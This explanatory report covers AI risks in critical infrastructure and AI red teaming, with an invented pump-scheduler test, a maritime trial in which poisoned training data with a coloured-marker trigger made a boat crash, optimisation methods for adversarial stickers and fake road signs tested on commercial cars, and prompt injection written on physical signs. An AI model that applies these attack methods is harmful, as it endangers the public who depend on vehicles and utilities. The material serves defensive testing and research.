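# AI in critical infrastructure: physical attacks, cyberattacks and critical failures, and what red teaming does about them

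## What are physical attacks, cyberattacks and critical failures, and what is AI red teaming?

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose loss would seriously harm public safety, health or the economy, such as power, water, transport and hospitals. Artificial intelligence (AI) now helps run many of them, and governments worry about three kinds of harm. A physical attack works through objects, signals or damage in the physical world. In 2018, for example, Dawn Song, Kevin Eykholt and other computer scientists showed that stickers on a stop sign could keep an image-recognition program from detecting it. A cyberattack works through data, software or network connections. In February 2024, US agencies and their foreign partners warned that Chinese state-sponsored hackers were trying to get into infrastructure systems so they would be ready to attack in a crisis, according to *Artificial Intelligence*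 (2024), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. A critical failure is a malfunction, with no attacker involved, that endangers people or stops an essential service. In 1986, software flaws in the Therac-25, a cancer radiotherapy machine, led to several deaths, as Spring and Bawa recount in *AI Red Teaming* (2024).

Only the stop sign example involved AI. The warning about Chinese hackers concerned infrastructure systems in general, and the Therac-25 ran conventional software with a race condition, a fault in which operations run in the wrong order and which is often hard to reproduce. All three harms therefore predate AI in infrastructure, but AI changes them. Red teaming, the practice of deliberately trying to make a system fail before people depend on it, is one way to find out how.

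### Where AI sits in a plant

The US government sorts critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, each with at least one lead federal agency. Many sectors depend on operational technology (OT), the computers and controllers that run physical equipment. Unlike a fault in office software such as a payroll program, a fault in OT can directly affect that equipment, for example by leaving a valve open.

Engineers often picture OT as a stack of levels, which they call the Purdue Model, and in joint guidance of December 2025 CISA and ASD's ACSC, the cyber security agencies of the United States and Australia, used it to show where AI fits. At the bottom, on level 0, are the field devices: sensors that measure things like pressure or flow, and actuators that move something. Their main contribution to AI is data, from which engineers train models and spot large deviations. On level 1, local controllers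 keep a single process or production line within its limits. Some modern ones run a small, ready-trained model that picks out abnormal readings on the spot or helps to hold the equipment in a known safe state. (Engineers call a mechanism that puts a system into a safer state when a part of it fails a failsafe.)

Level 2 holds the supervisory software and the screens operators use to watch a process. A model there can alert them to early signs of trouble in a machine. Level 3 covers the whole site and includes the historian, a store of past readings that a model can use to predict when equipment will need maintenance. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks, where a company may use a large language model (LLM) or an AI agent to improve the flow of work between engineers and the business side. An LLM is a program trained on text that answers in ordinary language, and an AI agent also takes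 actions.

Levels 0 to 3 typically use predictive models with one narrow job, while LLMs typically sit in the business layers above, sometimes working on data that the company has exported from the OT network. The consequences of an error also depend on the level. Somebody has to read a bad maintenance forecast on level 3 before acting on it, but a bad output on level 1 may reach the equipment before anybody has seen it.

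Most of this use of AI predates chatbots. Infrastructure operators have used AI for prediction and for detecting anomalies for many years, particularly in cyber defence, according to a 2024 workshop report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. When the lead agencies surveyed their sectors in early 2024, they found more than 150 beneficial uses of AI, and predictive AI was the most common kind, according to Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure*. Operators had mainly added AI to functions they had already partly automated. These findings are nearly three years old, and the agencies expected generative AI to change how operators use AI.

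### Two official ways of sorting the risks

The grouping of physical attacks, cyberattacks and critical failures comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Section 4.3 (Federal Register, 2023) gave the agencies responsible for critical infrastructure 90 days to assess how the use of AI might make that infrastructure "more vulnerable to critical failures, physical attacks, and cyber attacks", and required them to repeat the assessment at least once a year. Alejandro Mayorkas, then Secretary of Homeland Security, used the same three terms in April 2024, when the department published guidelines for infrastructure owners. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the notes to the US Code on CounselStack. He has since issued other rules, including a June 2026 order on AI and cyber defence, which Eastern Mirror's *Donald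 Trump signs AI order to boost cyber defence* covers.

Biden's order does not define "physical attacks", "cyberattacks" or "critical failures". Since the first two involve an attacker, the sensible reading is that a critical failure doesn't need one.

The Department of Homeland Security cut the subject up differently. In December 2023 its cyber security agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), sent the lead agencies a preliminary set of categories, which GAO reproduces:

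- Attacks using AI, where the attacker uses AI to automate, enhance, plan or scale a physical attack or a cyberattack.
- Attacks targeting AI systems, where the attacker manipulates an AI system that supports the infrastructure.
- Failures in AI design and implementation, where shortcomings in the planning, structure or running of an AI system cause it to malfunction.

A single event fits on both lists, as the examples below show, because Biden's categories describe what happens to the infrastructure and Homeland Security's describe the part AI plays in it.

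| What happens to the infrastructure | Attack using AI | Attack targeting AI | Failure of design or implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical attack | An attacker automates a physical assault on a site | Stickers hide a stop sign from a car's vision system | Does not apply |
| Cyberattack | AI-written messages trick staff into revealing sensitive information | An intruder corrupts the data from which a maintenance model learns | Does not apply |
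| Critical failure | Does not apply | Does not apply | A model loses accuracy after a plant changes its process, and operators miss a failing pump |

The empty cells follow from the definitions, but real cases are harder to classify. Reed's *Inside the DHS's AI security guidelines for critical infrastructure*, an article for IBM, lists brittleness among the common design failures. Brittleness roughly means that a system works in familiar conditions and breaks down outside them. The stickers exploit brittleness too, so the same weakness can lead to an accident one day and an attack another, and an investigator may not know at first which has occurred.

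In the column on attacks using AI, the victim need not own any AI. A small water company with no AI in its plant can still receive the AI-written messages, and it has no AI of its own to test. The model to test is the one the attacker might use, and only that model's developer or somebody with similar access can do much about the results. A different section of Biden's order covered this case. It required developers of the most capable models to report what their red teams had found about, among other things, the discovery of software vulnerabilities. It also required the Department of Energy to build tools for checking whether a model's outputs could threaten critical infrastructure.

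In the first official attempt to apply the three-part list, agencies catalogued risks without ranking them by priority. GAO examined the 17 assessments that nine lead agencies delivered under the order, which covered the 16 sectors and one subsector. All 17 identified uses of AI, but only one estimated how likely any of the harms was, and none combined likelihood with the size of the harm to determine a level of risk. The agencies pointed to the 90-day deadline, and GAO also blamed gaps in Homeland Security's initial instructions.

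### How an AI model goes wrong

Four terms describe most of the ways an AI system in a plant, a vehicle or a hospital can fail, either through an attack or on its own. An adversarial example is an input altered so that an AI system misreads it, like the stop sign with its stickers. Prompt injection is text that an attacker plants where a language model will read it and treat it as an instruction, for example in a document the model has to summarise. Data poisoning means corrupting training data so that the model behaves wrongly, sometimes only when a chosen trigger appears. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those in which it is used.

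Distribution shift can happen without an attacker. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn of a closely related problem called model drift, in which a model grows less accurate over time because it receives data unlike anything in its training. A change in the production process can be enough to cause it, even when the sensors work and nobody has broken in.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a standard classification of deliberate attacks on AI, last revised in March 2025 (NIST, 2025). According to the OECD's summary, it sorts attacks by what the attacker wants to damage, what access and abilities the attacker has, and how much the attacker knows about how the model learned. A threat model covers much the same questions by stating who might attack, what access they have, what they want and what harm would follow. Without a threat model, a tester's report that an attack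 worked doesn't show whether anyone could carry it out in practice.

### From war games to AI red teaming

Red teaming began as a military exercise. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) starts later, with American war games in which red stood for the Soviet Union. In both accounts, members of one's own side play the enemy to find weaknesses in a defence. Majumdar and colleagues emphasise the habit of mind more than the game. They write that after the intelligence failures of the early 2000s, the US Army taught officers to use red teaming to challenge the assumptions in their own plans.

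The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, applied the idea to computers in the 1980s, when independent evaluators began to play attackers against classified systems. In June 1997 the NSA acted as the red team in Eligible Receiver 97, a Defense Department exercise whose participants included power and communications companies, so red teaming involved critical infrastructure long before it involved AI. The current US definition, from NIST's glossary entry *red team*, is a group "authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack or exploitation capabilities". The group's purpose is to improve the defence by showing what a successful attack would do and which defences work.

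For AI, the definitions are newer and do not quite agree. In the Federal Register text of Biden's order, AI red-teaming is a "structured testing effort" to find flaws in an AI system, usually under controlled conditions and with the developers' help. (For OT, controlled conditions can mean a hardware-in-the-loop test, in which testers connect real controllers or sensors to a simulated process.) The flaws include harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and limitations of the system, so they go well beyond what an attacker could exploit. Spring and Bawa, both officials at CISA, define AI red teaming as "the third-party safety and security evaluation of AI systems". They treat it as part of testing, evaluation, verification and validation, the process engineers use to establish that a system is fit for its purpose. They consider this process for AI to be part of the one for software,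 which has existed for more than four decades.

In practice, the two definitions differ on who does the testing. A company whose own staff attack its model is red teaming under the order's definition but not under CISA's. An outside team working with the developer's help meets both. The case for internal testing is that developers know best where their system is weak, and the case for outside testing is that developers have the most to lose from a bad result. Both definitions describe structured testing in which people, or programs they run, deliberately try to make an AI system fail or misbehave.

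Spring and Bawa argue that the features people find alarming in AI were already present in conventional software. Conventional software has killed patients, automatic brakes have to cope with slick roads and unexpected pedestrians whether or not they contain AI, and changing a few bytes of the input to a web server can give an intruder control of the machine. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, reach a similar position by considering what an attacker would do. A driverless car is one or more AI models surrounded by many layers of ordinary software, and an attacker will target whichever part is weakest.

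Testers have mostly not examined AI models together with the systems around them. Sinha and colleagues draw on a review of 69 papers on cyber red teams and 99 on AI red teams. In none of the cyber papers did the team exploit an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported scanning the surrounding system or exploiting its ordinary software. Majumdar and colleagues similarly argue that AI red teams concentrate on the model and neglect the people and organisations around it. The review covers only published papers, and much commercial and government testing is never published, so the real gap may be smaller. Even a smaller gap would matter for a power station or a hospital, because the dangerous faults may well lie in the connection between the model and the controls.

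CISA bases its case for red teaming in infrastructure on a 2024 claim by Spring and Bawa. They wrote that AI developers "must prioritize conducting rigorous safety and security testing" to mitigate critical failures, physical attacks and cyberattacks, and called red teaming "a foundational component" of that work. They deliberately pair safety with security, and use NIST's definitions of both. Security is resistance to intentional, unauthorised acts, and safety means that a system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. Cyberattacks and physical attacks are primarily security problems, while critical failures are primarily safety problems.

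That makes the claim ambitious, because red teams developed their methods by imitating enemies, and a failure caused by a worn sensor or unusual snowfall involves no enemy. A team can still search for the conditions in which a system fails, but it can't use an adversary's aims to narrow the search.

After a red team finds a flaw, developers still have to fix it. Programmers often repair conventional software with a small change to the code, but Sinha and colleagues point out that many well-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix. Researchers have studied adversarial examples against image classifiers for more than a decade and made little progress. Conventional computing has a few similar cases, such as Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors. A red team may report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack achieves its stated goal, and the developer may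 lower that rate without bringing it to zero. The risk that remains after testing and repair is called residual risk. Sinha and colleagues recommend that designers plan for it by building systems that do not need the AI model to be secure, with other layers of protection around it.

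## How is a red-team test of an infrastructure AI carried out?

A red team that tests an infrastructure AI first writes a threat model and decides which outcomes count as harm. The testers then choose a safe place to test, search for failures and rate how serious each one is. Developers repair what they can, the team repeats the tests, and the operator decides whether to deploy the system. After each update, much of this work starts again.

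This section illustrates the steps with an invented water utility that pumps 10,000 cubic metres a day into a raised tank supplying a town. Every hour, an AI model forecasts demand and recommends which pumps to run over the next day, and an operator accepts or changes the schedule. Pump scheduling matters in practice because water systems use 7–8% of the world's electricity, mainly for pumping, according to *A Robust Predictive Control Method for Pump Scheduling in Water Distribution Networks* (2025).

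### Choosing what to test

The utility may also use AI to find leaks, answer customers and watch its fences, and it can't test every system equally hard. The usual approach is to rank systems by how likely harm is and how bad it would be. The utility can't get this ranking from the US sector assessments, because none of the 17 that GAO audited in 2024 measured both the likelihood and the impact of harm. Agencies proposed protective measures, such as validation tests and kill switches, in 16 of the assessments. But in ten of the 17 they didn't link measures to risks, and in the other seven they did so only in part.

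Better estimates may take time. CISA officials told GAO that there was little historical data on AI in these sectors, and that this might not change soon. Homeland Security agreed to fix the gaps in its guidance and planned to finish by March 2025. By February 2026, it had postponed the deadline to 31 March 2027, citing a wider review of infrastructure policy, and GAO still listed the recommendation as open.

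A utility therefore has to choose for itself which system to test first. The size of a harm is easier to estimate than its likelihood, because engineers can calculate how long a tank would take to empty, but nobody knows how often intruders will try to empty it. Ranked by size of harm, the pump scheduler comes before the customer chatbot.

In the scheduler's threat model, the team includes an outsider who has got into the network that carries meter readings and can alter them slightly. It also includes a contractor who can corrupt the model's training data, and problems that need no attacker, such as a stuck sensor or a heatwave over a public holiday. The team leaves out an intruder who already controls the pumps, because that intruder would not need to fool the model.

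### Deciding what counts as harm

A model can be badly wrong without harming anybody. In *The Dark Side of Digital Twins*, Homaei, González Morales and colleagues (2025) attacked a model that forecasts water use for a Spanish supply network. By making small, calculated changes to the temperature and water-use records it received, they raised its average error, already about 25%, to about 36%. A utility can't tell from that figure whether any taps would have run dry. *Gym4ReaL* (2025), a collection of simulated control problems, comes closer to measuring what a utility cares about by scoring a pump controller on the share of demand it meets and the risk that tanks overflow.

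The red team at the invented utility defines harm as too little pressure at any customer's tap, or a tank level below 1,200 cubic metres, the reserve for fighting fires. Suppose the tank holds 3,600 cubic metres and the model underestimates demand by 5%, or 500 cubic metres a day. Uncorrected, the error would use up the 2,400 cubic metres above the reserve in just under five days. But the model receives a new tank level every hour and schedules more pumping as the level falls, so the error does no harm. If the level sensor sticks at a high reading, the model stops making that correction and the tank drains. Testing forecast accuracy alone would not distinguish the two cases, because the forecast error is 5% in both.

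Majumdar and colleagues recommend that, before anyone builds the system, the utility have the people involved state what they want the system to do and what it must never do.

### From simulation to live trials

CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to begin on separate test equipment, using crude simulations that they can repeat quickly. Operators then move to more realistic tests, including hardware-in-the-loop tests, before putting the AI into the working plant for further trials.

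In a simulation, a program calculates flows, pressures and tank levels. The team can simulate thousands of days overnight, including days that would be disastrous in a real town. The results depend on how closely the simulated network matches the real one, which may have leaks or narrowed pipes that nobody has recorded. Many simulations also leave out the control computers. *Compound Environmental Operating Stress and Cyber-Induced Pump Disruption in Water Distribution Networks* (2026) imposed pump outages directly on a simulated network, so it could measure the effect on the water supply and the recovery time, but not how hard it would be for an intruder to stop the pumps. The paper points to another tool, WaCSim, which joins a similar water model to an imitation of the industrial communication network.

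For a hardware-in-the-loop test, the utility connects its real pump controller to the simulated tank. The team may now discover that a recommendation arrives too late or in a format the controller can't use. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that AI systems may not meet the strict timing requirements of OT. Because the water is still simulated, any mistake in the water model remains. The test bench also can't reproduce how a tired operator would act during a night shift.

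A live trial removes those gaps but restricts what the team can try. No utility will drain a town's tank to test the model, and a trial that runs from May to August will not show how the model handles a frozen pipe. The utility might first let the model make recommendations while the old rules run the pumps, and then let it schedule one pump with staff ready to take over. Researchers at ORNL, a US national laboratory, have gone further with water purification. They connected a physical system to a digital twin, which is a simulation kept up to date with live data. The twin changes the real settings at least every hour. An industry partner is testing the approach in a working water system.

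### Ways of searching for failures

Experts who test by hand draw on experience. Majumdar and colleagues recommend mixed teams, in which technical staff look for weaknesses in the model and specialists in the field judge the real-world effects. At the invented utility, an operator remembers a level sensor that once froze at 80% and asks what the scheduler would do in that case. Finding this failure requires no special software. But people can try only a limited number of cases in a day, and they tend to try the ones they can imagine.

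Random variation covers far more cases. A program changes demand, temperature and sensor readings thousands of times and records any harm. This suits testing for accidents, but it imitates an attacker poorly because an attacker aims at weaknesses.

Automated optimisation comes closer. A program makes a change, scores the result, keeps whatever made matters worse and tries again. With open-box access, meaning access to the model's internals, it can calculate which way to move each input. The simplest version takes a single step:

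x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

Here x is the original input, x′ the altered one and J the model's error. The gradient ∇ₓJ shows which way to change each input to increase the error, and ε sets the size of the change. A stronger method, projected gradient descent, starts from a small random change and takes many such steps while staying within a fixed limit, as *Identifying Trustworthiness Challenges in Deep Learning Models for Continental-Scale Water Quality Prediction* (2025) explains. Homaei and colleagues tried both methods on the Spanish forecasting model with ε at 0.01, which is probably 1% of each input's range, since they had rescaled their data. The single step raised the error to 35.6%, and the repeated steps raised it only slightly more, to 35.7%.

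With closed-box access, the program can use only the system's inputs and outputs. It usually needs many more attempts than with open-box access, but it can test the whole system. This matters for the scheduler because the team is looking for low water pressure rather than a large forecast error, and there may be no gradient through the pipes and pumps that the program can easily use. Closed-box access also resembles an outsider's position, although an attacker who steals or copies the model can use open-box methods.

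The invented team limits changes in the meter readings to 2%. Random changes of that size never push the pressure too low in 10,000 simulated days. An optimised search does so in 31 of 100 attempts, by delaying pumping until the evening peak. The clean random runs put a statistical limit on harm from ordinary meter errors but no limit on harm from deliberate ones. (Testers of driverless vehicles use related searches that favour situations likely to occur on the road.)

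### Severity, repair and retesting

The team rates the severity of an attack by how easy it is to carry out and what it would do, and for an accident it considers how often it would happen instead of how easy it is. The utility also considers how long its staff would have to notice the problem and step in.

*Invented findings for the invented pump scheduler*

| Finding | Severity | Repair | Retest |
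|---|---|---|---|
| The level sensor sticks at a high reading, and the tank falls below the fire reserve | Critical | A separate switch starts a pump when the water is low, whatever the model recommends | Reserve held in 50 of 50 runs with the real controller |
| Small changes to meter readings delay pumping, and pressure falls too low in 31 of 100 attempts | High | Software compares the meters with the flow out of the tank | Pressure too low in 4 of 100 attempts |
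| The model uses the old flow rate after staff replace a pump | Medium | Software compares expected and measured flow every day | Staff received a warning within a day in 20 of 20 runs |
| The forecast is 30% too high on public holidays, but tank and pressure stay within limits | Low | None, since the utility accepts a slightly higher power bill | Not retested |

The separate switch was the developers' second attempt at a repair. They had first added an alarm that sounded whenever the tank level stopped changing for an hour. The real level barely moves on quiet nights, so the retest produced repeated false alarms. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further mistakes. Majumdar and colleagues argue that organisations should track each finding and check that its repair causes no new problem, and that red teaming without this follow-up is merely a performance.

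### Release and later updates

The utility's managers decide whether to release the system, and they should set their limits on failures before they see the results. Otherwise they may be tempted to accept 4 failures in 100 just because that was the outcome. The rate applies only when an attacker is already inside the meter network, so the chance that the town loses pressure in a given year is much smaller, though nobody knows by how much.

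A fair decision also requires comparing the model with what it would replace. *Gym4ReaL* compares a trained pump controller with ordinary rules that respond to the tank level, and a utility can do the same. The managers in the invented example release the scheduler on condition that an operator approves every schedule and that the old rules take over if pressure or tank level crosses a set limit. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend such limits for returning to non-AI control.

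Testing continues after release. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, argued in its memo *Advancing Safe and Secure AI Systems* (2024) that a tested and repaired AI system is "safer" in the areas the team investigated, not "safe" in general. Updates can undo even those improvements. After each one, the utility should repeat every test that once failed and also run the search again from scratch, because the search program tuned its altered readings to the old model. Suppose the supplier retrains the scheduler. The old altered readings no longer have any effect, but a new search succeeds in 19 of 100 attempts, so the utility goes back to the previous version.

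### A real test at sea

*A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous Systems* (Walter, Barrett and Tam, 2023) applies a similar procedure to a real vessel. Under its framework, RED-AI, testers agree the scope, model the threats, attack the system, write a report and then retest. The checklist includes what is off limits and whom to call if something goes wrong.

The vessel was the Bauza, an uncrewed experimental boat belonging to the University of Plymouth and the Royal Navy. Staff on shore control it by satellite. If the link fails, an AI module checks the view from the front camera. The boat then stops only if the module detects an object, so it could hit a ship that the module misses.

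The team found weaknesses before it attacked anything. The module relied on a single kind of sensor and had no defences against manipulated images, and the team found no policy on attacks against AI. Some common development software had known security holes, most of which an update would close.

The team then poisoned the training data so that the model worked normally until a chosen coloured marker came into view. A boat running the poisoned model crashed into the vessel that carried the marker. For tests too dangerous for the Bauza, the researchers used a much smaller boat with the same AI model and controlled the throttle manually. The position of the sun affected the attack, and salt and water droplets on the camera housing weakened both the attack and normal detection. As a possible defence, the team tried a program to detect poisoned images, but it caught only 71% of them.

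Other attacks worked on a computer but were impractical at sea. By altering pixels, the team cut the model's confidence that it was looking at a boat from 0.82 to below 0.3, the threshold for detection. A real attacker would have to alter the live camera feed, at up to 60 frames a second, and anyone with that access could more easily take over the boat's computer. The researchers considered a printed patch on a nearby object far more likely, although they applied the patch digitally in their own example. They assessed theft of the model only on paper because they judged it so unlikely to succeed. Ranking the attacks by success rate alone would have placed the pixel attack much too high.

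The Bauza's module was an easy target because it was an undefended prototype, and the published account leaves out the repair and retest stages. The same researchers worked on repairs in *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness* (2025), where they combined cameras with radar and the radio messages in which ships report their positions. When they applied RED-AI to a basic version of this system, coordinated false signals to several sensors still fooled it. Further defences reduced the error from successful patch and spoofing attacks by up to 100%, but reduced the error from pixel changes combined across several inputs by at most 35%. Results at sea again differed notably from those in the laboratory.

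### Who should do the testing

The Plymouth researchers tested a boat that their own university operated, and Barrett had written a study of the AI module's design. This gave them access that few outsiders would get, but their arrangement falls short of the one Mikel Rodriguez calls for in MITRE's *Creating an AI Red Team to Protect Critical Infrastructure*. Rodriguez, who oversaw decision science research at MITRE, wants a red team that serves government, industry and universities without belonging to any single agency or company. It would keep companies' secrets but be open about the risks it found.

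Under Rodriguez's other criteria, the team should keep track of the attacks that real adversaries use, maintain a threat model that covers both likelihood and impact, and base its advice on measurements from working systems, since academic measures often have little bearing on operations. These criteria strengthen the case for an independent team, because a single water company may never see an attack on its AI, whereas a team that works across many companies could collect the incident data that the federal agencies lacked. MITRE's 2024 memo also recommends that independent parties test high-risk AI before the government buys it and while it is in use.

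MITRE would be an obvious choice to host such a team, so it has some interest in arguing for one. Outsiders also know less about a particular plant. At the invented utility, an outside specialist could have run the optimised search, but it took an operator to remember the frozen sensor.

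## How can AI be attacked through the physical world?

An attacker with no access to a machine's software can still change what its sensors receive, for example with a printed patch like the one the Plymouth team considered. A pattern on a road sign can mislead a camera, a sentence on a poster can redirect a robot that takes instructions in ordinary language, and false signals can mislead a laser scanner or a satellite receiver. An attacker can also break the machine, or the data centre it depends on, without knowing anything about AI.

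### How an altered sign fools a classifier

An image classifier assigns each picture a label from a fixed list. An attacker can search for a small change to the picture that produces a wrong label, much as the red team did with the pump scheduler's meter readings. But a change designed for one photograph usually fails on the road, because a different distance or angle, or a little camera noise, undoes it.

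In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) altered objects so that a classifier would mislabel them under varied viewing conditions. Their program tried the altered object at many random distances and angles and in different light, and kept the changes that raised the average chance of the wrong label. They then 3D-printed a turtle with a surface pattern the program had calculated. In 100 photographs from a wide range of viewpoints, a standard classifier labelled it a rifle in 82, a turtle in 2 and something else in 16.

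At about the same time, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, applied the idea to road signs. Their program looks for the change δ that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ · size(M · δ) + N(δ) + average over views v of L( f(x_v + T_v(M · δ)), wrong label )

- δ is the change in colour at each point of the sign.
- M is a mask, equal to 1 where a sticker may go and 0 everywhere else, since an attacker can't repaint the sky behind the sign. The researchers shaped it like graffiti, which most people ignore.
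- size(M · δ) measures how much the sign changes, and λ sets how heavily that counts.
- N(δ) is a penalty for colours that a printer can't reproduce.
- x_v is one picture of the sign. The set includes real photographs taken at different distances and angles and in different light, along with copies that software has cropped, brightened or distorted.
- T_v turns and shrinks the sticker to match that picture.
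- f is the classifier, and L is large when its output is far from the wrong label the attacker wants.

The program chooses the design with the highest average chance of producing the wrong label across all the conditions. Suppose one design has a 99% chance from 5 metres but only a 5% chance from 15 and 25 metres, while another has a 60% chance from all three. The first averages 36% and the second 60%, so the program chooses the second. Athalye and colleagues found that a wider range of conditions generally requires a larger change to the object. A sticker that works in every condition is therefore also easier for a passer-by to notice.

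Eykholt and colleagues used a few black and white stickers to make a classifier read a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the frames they filmed from a moving car. The result made the method famous, but it is now dated, and the conditions favoured the attacker. The researchers had trained the classifier themselves and had full access to it. Their software also cropped each picture to the sign, so the classifier only had to identify the sign. A car must first find the sign in a whole street scene, using a different kind of program called an object detector. The group extended its method to a detector in 2018.

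Research models, which are not the ones in the cars people drive, are still easy to fool. In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) placed patches around the edge of a sign, away from the numbers and arrows that drivers look at, and reached success rates of up to 90%.

### What happened with cars on sale

The best evidence on ordinary cars comes from Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), who presented *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* at the security conference NDSS in 2025. They borrowed or rented four car models from 2023 and 2024. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, they say only that the four are among the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs and one recognised both, which made five pairs of car and sign type.

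The team used three published attacks to try to hide the sign in each pair. The cars' software is secret, so the researchers calculated every pattern on a research model and hoped it would also work on the car. They used two research models for each attack, for a total of 30 combinations. They drove past each altered sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of an empty car park on sunny afternoons. They counted an attack as successful only if the car failed to show the driver the sign when the driver needed it.

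The attack had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations and worked in all three runs of the other two. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, which had mostly tried attacks made for one research model on another.

| Attack | Success on unfamiliar models in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2, the sticker method (2018) | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
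| SIB (2019) | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE (2022) | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

The published figures predicted poorly even which attack would work best. FTE had once worked on an unnamed commercial car, but it failed every time in these tests. Both successes came in stop-sign tests on the car that recognised both kinds of sign, and its stop-sign recognition was easier to fool than the research models. Wang and colleagues reported the problem to the car's manufacturer.

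The researchers suspected that the stickers' low success rate had to do with the cars' memory. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for 20 to 60 seconds and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there, even after a minute. Ordinary tracking software usually drops an object within about three seconds. A car with the longer memory has to recognise a sign only once during its approach, so a sticker that prevents recognition most of the time still fails.

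Memory can't be the whole explanation. The car without it resisted all six attacks, and two attacks fooled a car that did remember stop signs. Wang and colleagues call memory one possible major factor, and a test of four cars can't support a much stronger claim. Another likely reason is that the cars' models differ too much from the research models for the attack patterns to work on both. The team also estimates that its results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate looks high, because it counts every car sold by the five candidate brands, and the team tested only one model from each of four.

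### Hiding a sign and faking one

Memory has opposite effects on two kinds of attack. Suppose a car has n chances to recognise a sign as it approaches, and an attack works at each of them with probability p. To hide a real sign, the attack must work every time:

chance of hiding = pⁿ

To make the car register a sign that isn't there, the attack needs to work only once. It fails only if it fails at every chance, so:

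chance of faking = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| | Hiding, n = 20 | Faking, n = 20 | Hiding, n = 4 | Faking, n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.9 | 12% | almost 100% | 66% | 99.99% |
| p = 0.1 | almost 0% | 88% | 0.01% | 34% |

If faking a sign takes only one success but hiding one takes success every time, then over 20 chances a weak attack that works one time in ten is far more likely to fake a sign than a strong attack is to hide one.

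If a car takes about a second to recognise and store a sign, the car-park test gave it roughly twenty chances, because a car at 5 mph needs 22 seconds to cover 50 metres. At 30 mph it needs less than four seconds, which is why the table also shows n = 4. The researchers drove slowly for safety, which gave the cars many more chances to see the sign than they would have on a road. Hiding attacks may therefore work more than 6.67% of the time at normal speeds.

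Both formulas assume that success at one moment doesn't change the chance of success at the next. In reality the view changes little between moments. If a sticker that worked once always went on working, hiding and faking would be equally likely to succeed, each with probability p. Real attacks fall between these two extremes. The formulas also use the same p at every distance. Wang and colleagues let p vary with distance in their version, and this makes a large difference. Their sticker attack, when built with full access to a research model, hid the sign in almost every frame from beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. Its success rate averaged 56.8% over all distances, but only 6.6% once they allowed for memory.

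Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) later tested the prediction about fake signs on two commercial cars in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*. They used an image generator to make pictures that look like adverts or street art but that a sign-recognition model identifies as a sign. They drove the cars past the pictures ten times in each arrangement, clearing the cars' memory between runs. The cars displayed a 5 km/h speed limit or a children-crossing sign in 97% of runs. Under the formula, an attack with only a 16% chance of working at each of 20 independent moments would have the same success rate.

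The contrast between 97% and 6.67% fits the argument about memory but doesn't prove it, because the later study also used a newer attack, different signs and perhaps different cars. It also measured only what appeared on the display, so Ma and colleagues tested the effect on driving in a simulator, where a fake stop sign made the car stop in all ten runs. People could also see the pictures. Of 121 participants, 21% thought the team's image contained a real sign, and only 41% thought it likely to appear in daily life.

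Filtering out such pictures is hard. Using a research model, Ma and colleagues tested three programs that search for suspicious patches. NutNet was the most effective against the attack, but 44% of attacks still succeeded, and the model recognised just 4% of genuine signs while NutNet was running. NAPGuard preserved 97% of genuine detections but let 83% of attacks succeed.

A carmaker could instead require two detections in a row before the car stores a sign. With 20 independent chances, this would cut the success rate of a fake sign with p = 0.1 from 88% to 16%, but raise that of a hiding attack with p = 0.9 from 12% to 84%. Comparing the camera's result with a map avoids this trade-off in many places, since a map can reveal both a missing stop sign and one that shouldn't be there. The comparison works less well at roadworks, where genuine signs appear overnight. Wang and colleagues checked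 the websites and manuals of 13 brands with sign recognition and, for 12 of them, found no evidence that the cars combine the camera with any other source.

A red team can test these attacks on a closed track. It should try hidden and fake signs at normal road speeds and record what the car does, because the share of misread camera frames can be a badly misleading guide to how the car will behave. A better camera model won't help if somebody takes a sign down, so the car also needs a map that shows the sign, and a repair crew has to replace it.

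### Signs that give orders

The attacks so far use patterns that mean nothing to a human reader. Some experimental robots and driving systems now use large vision-language models, which take in pictures and text and answer in words. Because these models can read, an attacker can put a prompt injection on a written sign instead of in a document.

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) tested how well attackers can use signs against a vehicle's AI model. The researchers' program varied a sign's words and colours, tried the combinations on a model and kept those that worked across many different pictures. The paper assumes an attacker who can't touch the vehicle or its software, but who knows the vehicle's task and the developer's standing instructions to the model, and can send the model test pictures beforehand.

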